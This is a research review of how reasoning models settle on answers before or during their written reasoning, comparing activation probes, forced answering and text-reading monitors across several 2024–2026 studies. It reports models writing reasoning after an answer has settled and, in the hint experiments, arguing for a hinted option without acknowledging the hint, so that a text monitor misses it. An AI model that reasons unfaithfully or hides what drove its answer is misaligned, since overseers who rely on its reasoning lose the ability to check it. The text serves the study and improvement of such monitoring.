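In arithmetic, researchers can control how many steps an answer takes. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" and asked for A. Finding B takes one step and finding A takes two. For every variable, they trained a separate linear probe at each token and layer on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000. They used the best accuracy at any point in the question to measure what the model had worked out before writing.

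In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes recovered one-step values with at least 99% accuracy before the model wrote anything. Accuracy was 46 to 55% for two-step values and 25% for a three-step value. Once the model was writing, accuracy reached 100% for all the values it needed. Other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, had broadly similar results on the main two-step problem. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models solve single steps while reading the question and do longer calculations during the written reasoning.

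The accuracy of 46 to 55% may overstate how many of the two-step problems the model had solved in advance. Every value was a single digit, so an equation such as A = 7 + B leaves only 7, 8 and 9 as possible values of A. A probe could use this narrowing to do much better than one in ten, even if the model had not yet computed A.

One version of the problem included an extra variable, C, that the model didn't need. The model could have learned from the worked examples in the prompt that C was irrelevant, but probes still recovered C with 99% accuracy before the model began writing. While it was writing, they recovered C with at most 35% accuracy. The model apparently worked out whatever it could in one step, whether or not it needed the result. So probes can decode a value before the reasoning starts even if that value isn't part of any answer the model has settled on.

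### Comparing the probe with a classifier on the prompt text

A model computes the activation at the last prompt token from the prompt alone, so some of what a probe finds there may also be visible in the prompt's wording. In the Social Chemistry task, for example, the model has to judge whether "Keeping things clean" is appropriate. A program that had learned only which words tend to describe good behaviour could predict "yes" without any information about the model's decision.

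To measure how much of a probe's performance could come from the prompt's wording alone, researchers can train a classifier on the text of the same prompts, with the same labels, and compare its AUC with the probe's. Cox and colleagues report no such classifier, so it is unclear how much their probe's near-perfect score on Social Chemistry depends on anything beyond the wording.

Esakkiraja and colleagues' main analysis of tool calls also includes no text classifier. In one example, the user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changes the volume, and the probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.16. In another, the user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model has a tool that searches for salons, and the probability is 0.9992. A person who saw only these prompts would make the same predictions. Their second benchmark also combines a collection of requests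 that a tool can fulfil with a collection of requests that don't match any tool, so a probe could score well by detecting which collection a prompt came from.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) makes the comparison on a similar decision. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether an assistant should speak up, perhaps to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes on the activations before the reasoning. Their baseline was TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts.

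| Model | AUC from activations before any reasoning | AUC from prompt text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it decides | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to decide at once, reasoning switched off | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the first reasoning token, the reasoning model's activations gave little evidence of a decision beyond what the words of the conversation suggested. The probe's AUC was 0.664, which differed from the text classifier's by 0.033, within the uncertainty that Mendi and Bent report. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

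The second row shows that the probe could find an early decision. This version of the model gives its decision as the next token, so the decision has to be present in the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe detected it almost perfectly, which the text classifier couldn't do. The models in the two rows differ in training as well as in whether they reason, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of switching reasoning off. The original model would have been a poor comparison because, without reasoning, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

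Mendi and Bent used several other controls:

- They chose the layer using the training questions only.
- They trained probes on shuffled labels, which shows how high a score can go when there is nothing to learn. For a probe with five categories, where guessing gives 0.20, the shuffled version reached about 0.29. Boppana and colleagues also trained a copy of their probe on random labels and found that it did no better than chance.
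- They compared examples within the same type of conversation. In the mixed data, many of the "stay silent" examples came from ordinary dialogue and the "speak up" examples from specially written scenarios, so a probe could have learned to separate the sources.

The result depends on the format of the text. Mendi and Bent obtained it with three-line contexts. On complete conversations, the activations did contain a modest early signal beyond the text baseline, though it was far weaker than the signal after the reasoning. A probe trained on the three-line contexts performed near chance on the complete conversations, so researchers can't assume that a probe will work on a different kind of prompt.

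A probe that beats a text classifier hasn't necessarily detected a decision either. The prompt determines the activation, so a strong enough classifier could in principle match any pre-generation probe. TF-IDF is a weak classifier that ignores word order, and a probe may beat it only because the activations capture the prompt's meaning. For example, before the reasoning, Mendi and Bent's five-category probe identified what kind of contribution the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51. The activations at that point gave little sign of whether the model would speak.

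### Testing on the model's errors

If a model is usually right, its answer usually matches the correct one, so a probe that detects one will seem to detect the other. Such a probe may only show that the model has information about the correct answer, which it might or might not use in its own. In the arithmetic experiments of Kudo and colleagues, the models solved nearly every problem and the probes learned to predict the correct values, so the results can't show whether the probes detected the models' own answers or only information about the correct ones.

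Computing the AUC on only the questions the model got wrong directly tests whether a probe detects the model's own answer or the correct one. With two possible answers, a probe that detects the correct answer will score close to 0 on these questions, and one that detects the model's answer will score close to 1. The test needs enough errors of both kinds, "yes" when the truth is "no" and the reverse.

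The published figures of Cox and colleagues allow a rougher check. If a model's error rate is e, a probe that detected only the correct answer could reach an AUC of at most 1 − e/2 for the model's own answers, however the errors were split between "yes" and "no". Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on 67.2% of the Anachronisms questions, so its ceiling is 0.84, but its probe scored 0.988. Unless many of the other 32.8% were unreadable responses rather than errors, the probe must have predicted a large share of the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The probes also exceed the ceiling for every other model on Anachronisms and for all five models on Social Chemistry, but for none on Logical Deduction.

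This makes it unlikely that the highest scores come only from knowledge of the correct answer. The comparison with a prompt-text classifier is still needed, because misleading wording could lead the model and the classifier to the same mistake.

### Separating the answer from expected success

A probe may also detect how likely the model is to succeed. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict, before a model wrote its first token, whether its reasoning would end in a correct answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of mathematics problems, chosen so that half of the model's answers were correct. Each combination of model and problem set had 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

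The probes were right 60 to 76% of the time. BERT, an older language model trained on the text alone, was right 54 to 69% of the time. The probes did better in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points, although the smallest gap could be due to chance. So the activations contain some information about expected success, but much of it is also in the text of the problem.

A probe that detects only a model's expected success can appear to detect an early answer if the model tends to give one particular answer to questions it finds hard. Suppose a model must say whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and it usually says "no" when it loses track. It answers "yes" to 80 of 100 easy questions and to 20 of 100 hard ones. A probe that scored every easy question high and every hard question low would predict the model's answers with an AUC of 0.80, even if the model had not yet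 formed an answer to any of them.

To check for this, a researcher can train a second probe to predict success, sort the test questions into groups with similar predicted success, and compute the answer probe's AUC within each group. In the example, the AUC would fall to 0.50 for both the easy and the hard questions.

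## Tracking the answer while the reasoning is being written

A pre-generation probe gives one reading per question. Finding when an answer settles requires readings at many points in the written reasoning, which a similarly simple probe usually can't provide.

### Why one token is not enough

The last token of the prompt has the same role in every question, so information about the answer tends to collect there in a similar form each time. A token in the middle of a long response has no fixed role. It may be the word "the" in a sentence about Jupiter's moons, with activations that mostly help predict the next word. The model doesn't have to copy its current answer into that token's activations, because attention lets it retrieve the answer at later tokens from wherever it was computed.

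Boppana and colleagues trained a linear probe on single tokens from all parts of DeepSeek-R1's responses to four-option questions. The probe was 31.9% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing, and it did slightly better than chance only in the later layers and towards the end of a response.

An attention probe reads many tokens and learns which ones to use. It computes a score for each token from that token's activation vector h, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and classifies the weighted average:

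weight of token j = exp(q · h_j) / (sum of exp(q · h_k) over all tokens k read so far)

The vector q is learned in training. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the average depends mostly on the third token. A plain average would give each token a weight of one third, and in a long response, thousands of other tokens would dilute the few informative ones.

Boppana and colleagues cut each training response at random points and labelled every piece with the answer the model eventually gave, because a probe trained only on complete responses could learn to detect the sentence near the end where the model states its answer. They could then run the probe at any position and get a probability for each option. Its accuracy was 88.0%, averaged over all positions in each response and then over questions.

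The random-label control described earlier gives weaker support than they think for the view that the probe reads the answer rather than working it out. Nothing can predict random labels on new questions, so a probe that had learned to work out answers from the question would also have failed. Forced answering is a better check because it involves no trained probe.

### Three readings of the same response

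The main experiment used two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They answered multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

At each point in a response, Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's final answer in three ways. The attention probe used the activations, forced answering used the model's probabilities for the four answer letters, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash monitor used the text written so far.

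On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor was much less accurate at first and then caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. The probes used on GPQA-Diamond had been trained on MMLU-Redux, and their average accuracy fell to 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS.

Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast in a performativity rate, which compares how fast the monitor and the probe improve. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, subtract the probe's slope from the monitor's at intervals of 5% of the response, and average the results. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the response and the monitor's from 15% to 95%. The probe gains 0.10 and the monitor 0.80, so the rate is 0.70. If both rose steadily from 30% to 90%, the rate would be 0,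 meaning that the written reasoning reveals the model's progress towards an answer as fast as the model makes it.

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Because the rate compares slopes, it ignores a constant lead. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor would have a rate of 0. R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond is therefore compatible with some of its answers being readable from the start. At the start of the reasoning, the probe, forced answering or both already gave the eventual answer about 60% of the time, whereas at least one of two independent guesses would match it 44% of the time.

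GPT-OSS fits the contrast between easy and hard questions less well, because its rate on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. The probe's weak transfer can't fully explain this, since forced answering gives a similar figure.

The two example questions from earlier help explain the averages. In the "New World Order" response, the probe's prediction is fixed from the beginning and only the text changes, so the response widens the gap. In the Python response, the probe's prediction moves from B to C at about the same point as the text, so the response adds little to the gap.

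The probes were also less accurate on smaller models. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Average probe accuracy was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. In the smallest model, the probes could barely decode the answer until the second half of the reasoning. This is probably because small models have to work out answers that R1 can recall from memory. But R1 was also trained differently from its imitators, and the probes failed at many layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, possibly because probe training was unstable, so the differences in accuracy cannot be attributed to size alone.

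Boppana and colleagues say in their summary of the work that "performative" isn't meant to imply deception. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which encourages text that is relevant and mostly true but does little to encourage brevity or an early statement of the conclusion. Long reasoning after the model has settled on an answer is therefore an expected result of such training.

### Changes of mind in the text

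If a model's reasoning is often for show, its uses of "wait" or "actually" might be too. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of inflection point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. These responses had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS had higher rates but showed the same pattern, with 0.053 per step in the high-confidence responses and 0.096 in the others.

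They conclude that inflection points are mostly genuine and occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. A ratio of about two to one is too weak to support "almost exclusively". Based on R1's published rates, roughly one inflection point in seven came from a response in which the probe was confident throughout. "Wait" is therefore some evidence that the model is undecided, but a reader can't rely on any single instance.

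Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order in which the activations and the text change. If a written change of mind reflects an internal one, the two should occur close together. In R1's MMLU-Redux responses, a reconsideration was about twice as likely in the ten steps after a 20% shift in the probe's top probability as in stretches without one. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 59% after a shift and 35% without one. On GPQA-Diamond, the pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. All of these results depended heavily on the window size and the shift size.

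### What the monitor had to do

Part of the gap between the probe and the monitor comes from the monitor's instructions. Gemini could reply "N/A" and was not meant to solve the question itself. It was also instructed to treat a discussion of the options as neutral and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

A monitor that follows these rules has almost no basis for naming an answer at the start of a response, however easy the question is. The probe always gives a most likely option, and it was trained on thousands of examples of the model's answers. A person who knows what "New World Order" means could also have predicted R1's answer before R1 wrote anything, since R1 is usually right about such things. Gemini probably could have too, but its instructions didn't allow it.

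The gap therefore shows how long the text takes to reveal the answer, rather than how early an outside observer could have predicted it. To separate the two, researchers could make the monitor choose an answer at every point in the reasoning and compare its choices with those of a second monitor that sees only the question.

This objection doesn't explain the difference between the two tests, because the monitor followed the same rules on both. The difference comes mainly from the other two methods, which start high on MMLU-Redux and low on GPQA-Diamond. Forced answering also shows that R1 could often answer the easier questions immediately. That result is solid but less dramatic than the word "theater" suggests, since we would expect a large model to be able to recall a fact without writing several paragraphs first.

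### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues look for the sentence at which the forced answer settles, without using a monitor. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond. They kept only responses to questions that the model couldn't answer correctly without reasoning.

One method is to measure the model's confidence in its forced answer after each sentence of reasoning. The sentence with the largest rise in confidence is called the commitment boundary. If confidence is 0.30 before any reasoning and then 0.32, 0.35, 0.88 and 0.90 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.53.

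Every response has a largest rise in confidence, and therefore a boundary, so the meaningful result is how sharp that rise is. In 3,119 responses from GPT-OSS 20B to MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across all the models and tests, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values. In these responses, the model seems to settle on its answer in one step and keep it.

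The boundary's position varied more between models than between tasks. Gemma typically reached it after 13 to 23% of the reasoning, depending on the test, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68%.

Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on AIME problems to check that the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. In one condition, they cut the reasoning off at the boundary and altered numbers before it. In the other, they kept the full text and altered only the numbers after the boundary.

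| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The conditions aren't quite symmetrical, because the model had no later text to correct the early numbers when they were wrong, but could still see the correct early numbers when the later ones were wrong. More than a quarter of answers changed in the last case, so the model doesn't ignore the text after the boundary. It may be copying from that text, as in Garcia's experiments with the answer line. Scalena and colleagues call this later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no effect on the answer, but they caution that it could serve purposes that forced answering doesn't measure.

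The model seems to still be working out its answer in the text before the boundary. Some responses went directly from no clear answer to the final one, and others passed through one or more confident wrong guesses. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B's responses with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. Separate responses to the same problem tended to include the same wrong guesses, which suggests the guesses reflect the structure of the problem rather than random noise.

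Finding the boundary by forced answering takes one run per sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to find it from the activations. The probe reads the last token of each sentence in a window of recent sentences. It predicts whether the model has no guess, a temporary guess or its final guess, but not which answer the model will give, so it can be used on open-ended problems, where a probe with four fixed options could not. Averaging the activations of all the tokens in the window always worked worse than using only these last tokens, so a single token inside a response can carry useful information if it comes at a consistent place, such as the end of a sentence.

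After training on MATH-500 problems, the probe detected the boundary in 92% of new responses to similar problems for GPT-OSS 20B, 98% for Qwen3-14B and 62% for Gemma. The paper's appendix, however, gives 95% for Gemma's best probe. On the other three tests, the rates ranged from 69 to 99%. On MATH-500, the probe fired exactly at the boundary in only 4 to 27% of responses, and the median delay was 9 to 30% of the reasoning. The probe is better at detecting that an answer has settled than at locating when it settled, but this is still enough for stopping generation early, which a later section discusses.

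Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary within a response as before it, so the words alone seem to be a poor guide to whether the model is still deciding. Boppana and colleagues found fewer changes of mind in confident responses, but they compared whole responses and asked Gemini to mark only genuine changes of course.

### Agreement at each step

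A third measure compares the activations with the text at every step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, applied it to nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven reasoning tests. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's own final conversion into token probabilities to the residual stream at some layer, skipping the remaining layers. This method doesn't require training a probe. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it.

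Suppose a response has ten steps, the logit lens passes 0.3 at step 3, and the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The two disagree on steps 3 to 7, so the agreement is 50%. Agreement averaged 61.9% over all models and tests, and varied much more between tests than between models. It ranged from 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of formal logic problems to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task.

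Models are not necessarily hiding a settled answer in the other 38% of steps, because agreement also falls when the text contains the answer before the logit lens detects it. The text may appear to contain the answer when the model has only listed the options.

Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five types. In 58.0% of them, the probability barely changed from one step to the next. They interpret these steps as text written after the answer had settled, and call them confabulated. The percentage is of detected mismatches rather than of steps or responses, and many steps fell under more than one type.

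Replacing the text of purely confabulated steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a response at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random one. Steps written after an answer has settled tend to come late, when more of the work is done, so position could account for some of that advantage, though the replacement result is harder to explain this way.

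One of their results runs against the contrast Boppana and colleagues found between easy and hard questions. Across 35 combinations of model and test, agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more (r = −0.42). The association comes largely from ProsQA, and a rank correlation was not significant. On one ProsQA problem, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had settled on its answer by the first step but kept writing. The correlation is not robust enough to overturn the earlier finding, but the ProsQA results show that a model can need written reasoning for a type of task and still settle early on some questions.

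The logit lens here tracks only the correct answer, so it misses early commitment to a wrong one. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looked for such commitment in questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong. The researchers scored the answer options at the start of the reasoning and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was ahead by the halfway point and stayed ahead at every later check. In the other two-thirds, it took a lasting lead only in the second half. Because each response was checked only five times, a brief switch to another option between checks would have been missed.

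### Answers that are lost and recovered

The clearest evidence that a model can change its answer after settling on one comes from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The other evidence so far suggests that settled answers don't change. The study compared three published versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, on addition problems. The first was trained on example responses, the second was trained further on preferences between responses, and the third, the finished model, had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

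In one experiment with 100 problems, the first and last versions gave the right sum 99% and 98% of the time without any reasoning. Each version was then given the first two-thirds of its own reasoning and asked for the answer.

| Version | No reasoning | First two-thirds of its own reasoning | Complete reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on examples | 99% | 19% | 89% |
| Finished model | 98% | 17% | 95% |

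The answers were nearly always correct before the reasoning began, mostly wrong in the middle of it, and correct again at the end. Accuracy followed the same U shape in a second experiment with four- and six-digit sums, regardless of which version wrote the reasoning and which one answered.

That second experiment also measured when answers became stable, meaning that they stayed correct from then on, across 18 combinations of writer, reader and problem length. Halfway through the reasoning, 0 to 18.8% of answers were stable, depending on the combination. The range was 0 to 44.4% at 80% of the way through, and 40.0 to 84.4% at the last measured point. These figures could not have reached 100%, because the measured reasoning often left out the final line containing the sum and the sample included responses that ended in a wrong answer.

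Halfway through a column addition, the latest lines are about single digits and carries. If someone interrupts after "5 + 1 (carry) = 6" and asks for the answer, those lines make the model more likely to output 6. The fall in the middle therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the sum. The study notes that enough information for the full sum may still be present elsewhere in the activations.

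*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) offers terms for this situation. It defines π as the probability that an answer forced now would be correct, and Φ as the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. When the reasoning ends, the two are equal, but before that they can be far apart. In the Olmo experiment, π was about 0.19 for the first version after two-thirds of the reasoning, while 90% of its responses ended correctly. (That paper uses "commitment" for π, which is a narrower sense than the one used here.)

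Another result from the Olmo study doesn't depend on interrupting the reasoning. The first version's own reasoning ended in a wrong sum on 10 of the 100 problems, but it gave the right sum on all 10 when it answered directly. When it was given the full faulty reasoning again, it repeated the wrong sum every time. The finished model did so on 7 of the 10. The right answer was therefore available early, but reasoning could replace it with a wrong one, so those early answers were not committed under the definition used here.

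A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the answer. In the study, linear probes on the last prompt token predicted a digit of the sum with about 23% accuracy on average, slightly worse than always guessing the most common digit. Yet the model could almost always produce the whole sum from the same prompt. The probes may have failed because they were trained on fewer than 200 problems, or because the sum isn't stored at that token in linear form.

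*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found late commitment without forcing the model to answer early. It used puzzles with more than one valid solution and cut the model's reasoning at various points. From each cut, it let the model continue many times and counted how often it reached its original solution. In the typical response, the share of continuations that did so first passed 90% after 40 to 80% of the reasoning, depending on the model and the size of the puzzle. The share rose over much of the reasoning and jumped when the model wrote its first trial assignment. The models needed written reasoning for these puzzles, since the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points with reasoning switched off.

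### What separates early from late commitment

Difficulty explains part of the disagreement. R1 could answer many recall questions immediately but needed its reasoning for many of the harder ones, and the puzzles with several solutions fit the same pattern. Addition is an exception, because the Olmo models found the sums easy but their forced answers still went wrong midway through the reasoning. One likely reason is that working through a sum produces many numbers that compete with the answer, while recalling the meaning of a phrase does not. The imitation models in Boppana and colleagues' study may show a similar effect. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the accuracy of forced answering fell in the second half of the reasoning, although the probe's didn't. Boppana and colleagues suggest that an interrupted model relies too heavily on whatever it was working on at the time.

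The choice of responses matters at least as much. The filter that Scalena and colleagues used would have removed nearly all of the Olmo addition problems, and many of the recall questions on which R1 looked most performative, because the models could answer them without reasoning. Their finding that answers don't change is compatible with the Olmo finding that answers get lost, since they studied models that began without the answer and the Olmo models began with it. The filter may also be why Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the task, since it discards most of the easy problems.

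Models also differ, as Gemma's early boundary shows, but no study isolates the cause. Li and colleagues come closest, comparing three Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from R1. The distilled model's activations agreed with its text about as often as the original's at 7 billion parameters, slightly more often at 14 billion and less often at 32 billion, where a single test accounted for most of the drop. At 32 billion, the types of mismatch changed more than the rate of agreement. Confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, and strong contradictions between the activations and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. In the Olmo study, all three stages of training produced answers that stabilized late, so reinforcement learning doesn't appear to cause them.

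An answer can count as settled or unsettled depending on the definition. If Olmo were forced to answer two-thirds of the way through its response to a typical addition problem, it would usually give a wrong sum, so the answer looks unsettled. If it were allowed to continue many times from the same point, most of the continuations would probably reach the right sum, so the answer would look settled. The forced answer is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to stop the model there, because it is the answer they would get. Sampling continuations is more useful for finding out whether the rest of the reasoning can still change the outcome.

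## Comparing a probe with a monitor on questions that contain a hint

Tracking an answer through one response can show when it settles, but not whether something in the prompt pushed the model towards it. Testing for that influence requires comparing answers to the same question with and without a hint, as described earlier. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, March 2026) uses such pairs in the most direct test so far of a pre-generation probe against a monitor that reads the complete reasoning. Each pair provides a label for the hinted response, and the probe and the monitor then predict that label without access to the unhinted response.

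### The paired questions

The correct answer to the planet question at the beginning was (C) Jupiter. Suppose a researcher adds a hint that points to (D) Saturn and compares the model's answer with its answer without the hint.

| Answer without the hint | Answer with a hint for D | Label |
|---|---|---|
| C | D | Motivated |
| D | D | Aligned |
| C | C | Resistant |

Mirtaheri and Belkin call it "motivated reasoning" when a model moves to the hinted option and then argues for it without acknowledging the hint. The three labels don't cover every pair, since a hint for D could also move the model from C to A.

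They used three kinds of hint:

- A sycophancy hint is a sentence after the question stating that an expert indicates a particular answer.
- A consistency hint puts the words "Correct choice: D" at the start of the model's own response, so that they look like its first guess.
- A metadata hint puts the letter in an XML tag named "correct-choice" before the question, as if an answer key had been left in the file.

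"Before the reasoning" has an odd meaning for the consistency hint, because when the reasoning starts, the response already contains an answer that the model didn't choose.

The three models were Qwen3-8B, a Llama 3 model and a Gemma 3 model, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets: MMLU (the general-knowledge test from which MMLU-Redux derives), ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA, and AQuA (algebra word problems). MMLU and ARC-Challenge have four options per question, and the other two have five. The three models, four datasets and three hints made 36 conditions, and Mirtaheri and Belkin trained separate probes for each. An earlier paper, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, studied the same problem with one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MMLU alone.

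Models differ in how often they follow hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested six kinds of hint on twelve open models and found that the average share of answers that moved to the hinted option ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Sycophancy hints were the second most effective, metadata hints the fourth and consistency hints the fifth. The number of motivated examples therefore depends on the model and the hint, and a probe's score in one condition is a poor predictor of its score in another.

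### The Recursive Feature Machine

The main probe was a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which can use several directions in activation space at once and respond to them non-linearly. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the method, and *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language model activations. Belkin co-wrote *Aggregate and conquer*, so the 2026 study tests a method from his own group.

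An RFM alternates between two steps. The first is a kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new activation x from its similarity to each of the n training activations x₁ to xₙ:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ), where K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

K is close to 1 when two activations are near each other and falls towards 0 as they move apart. L sets how quickly it falls. Fitting chooses the weights α so that f comes close to the training labels, with a penalty on overly complicated fits. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. It starts as the identity matrix, which counts every direction equally.

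The second step replaces M. The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) records how strongly the prediction at xᵢ would respond to a small change in each entry of the activation. The new M is the average, over the training activations, of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose:

M = (1/n) [∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ]

Directions that strongly affect the predictions get a large weight in this matrix. The regression then runs again with the new distances, and the process repeats. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds.

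Suppose activations have two entries and the label depends only on the first. At the start, (0, 0) is 5 units from (3, 4) and 4 units from (0, 4). After the first regression, the gradient is (2, 0) at half of the training points and (−2, 0) at the other half. Multiplying either gradient by its transpose gives a matrix with 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so M is that matrix. The distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is now √(4 × 3²) = 6, and the distance to (0, 4) is 0. The next regression will treat activations that differ only in the second entry as the same.

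With real gradients, an irrelevant direction usually loses influence without vanishing. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a related family of kernels, where one round amplifies the relevant directions and leaves the rest essentially unchanged.

In the example, the plain average of the gradients is zero because the prediction rises along the first entry at half the points and falls at the other half. The products don't cancel, so the RFM still finds the direction. A linear probe's output can only rise or fall steadily along a direction, so the probe would miss a label that is "yes" in the middle and "no" at both ends.

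This flexibility helps only sometimes. Beaglehole and colleagues compared how well probes on single layers of Llama 3.1 8B detect hallucinations, which are false statements that the model makes up. On the HaluEval benchmark, logistic regression reached 92.8% accuracy and the RFM 91.6%. When they applied the same probes to a more general set of hallucinations, the RFM reached 82.0%, linear regression 78.6% and logistic regression 71.0%. On two smaller benchmarks, the RFM led linear regression by less than two points, well within the uncertainty.

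Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a linear probe on the same data. The RFM did as well or better in most conditions, and its advantage was clearest before the reasoning. At the end of the reasoning, the RFM did better on Qwen and Gemma, but the linear probe did better on Llama.

They drew test questions from a different pool than training questions and chose among 18 RFM settings by AUC on a fifth of the training pool. The main results use the last layer, a favourable choice because detection improved with depth in all three models.

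### The monitor's instructions

The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small model that OpenAI recommends for classification and summaries. It received the prompt with the hint, the tested model's complete reasoning and final answer, and a description of the hint and the letter it pointed to. It judged whether the tested model would probably have chosen differently without the hint, and returned a verdict and a score from 0 to 1. If the two disagreed, the researchers repeated the query. They computed the monitor's AUC from the scores.

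The instructions gave the monitor an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use, because they specified where to find the suspicious influence. But the monitor never saw the response to the unhinted question, so it had to estimate what a particular small model would have answered without the hint. A written argument for Saturn may contain nothing that helps with this estimate, even if a careful reader can see that the argument is bad.

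### Results before and after the reasoning

The direct comparison covers only motivated and aligned responses, which all end in the hinted option. Anyone who knows the hint can identify a resistant response from its final answer, so including resistant responses would have made part of the monitor's task trivial.

At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUC was well above the monitor's for Qwen and Gemma, and higher by a smaller margin for Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that Llama's activations contain less accessible information about the hint by then, perhaps because Llama processes hints differently. The choice of probe may also explain part of the smaller margin, since the linear probe did better on Llama at that stage.

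Before the reasoning began, the probe did about as well as the monitor did with the complete text. This result bears most directly on early commitment, because the probe could use only the model's processing of the prompt. The reasoning may have added little to what the activations already contained, or it may have contained useful evidence that the monitor, GPT-5-nano, failed to use.

A probe that runs before the reasoning can't use the answer to exclude resistant responses, because the model hasn't answered yet. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained another set of probes to separate motivated responses from aligned and resistant ones together. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. These figures are averages over datasets or over hint types, so single conditions may lie outside the range. No monitor was compared at this stage because it would have no reasoning to read. At the lower end of the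 range, the probe ranks a motivated response above another response in about two pairs out of three, a modest result for a probe that Mirtaheri and Belkin propose as a gate before generation.

The paper illustrates the difference between the detectors with an ARC-Challenge question. Qwen3-8B answered A without a hint but switched to B when given a metadata hint for B. Its reasoning argued for B without mentioning the hint. GPT-5-nano classified the answer as not motivated by the hint, while the RFM scored the response 0.954 and correctly flagged it. Because the researchers chose this clear case as an illustration, it doesn't show how often the detectors disagree or which is usually right when they do.

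### Recovering the hinted option from the activations

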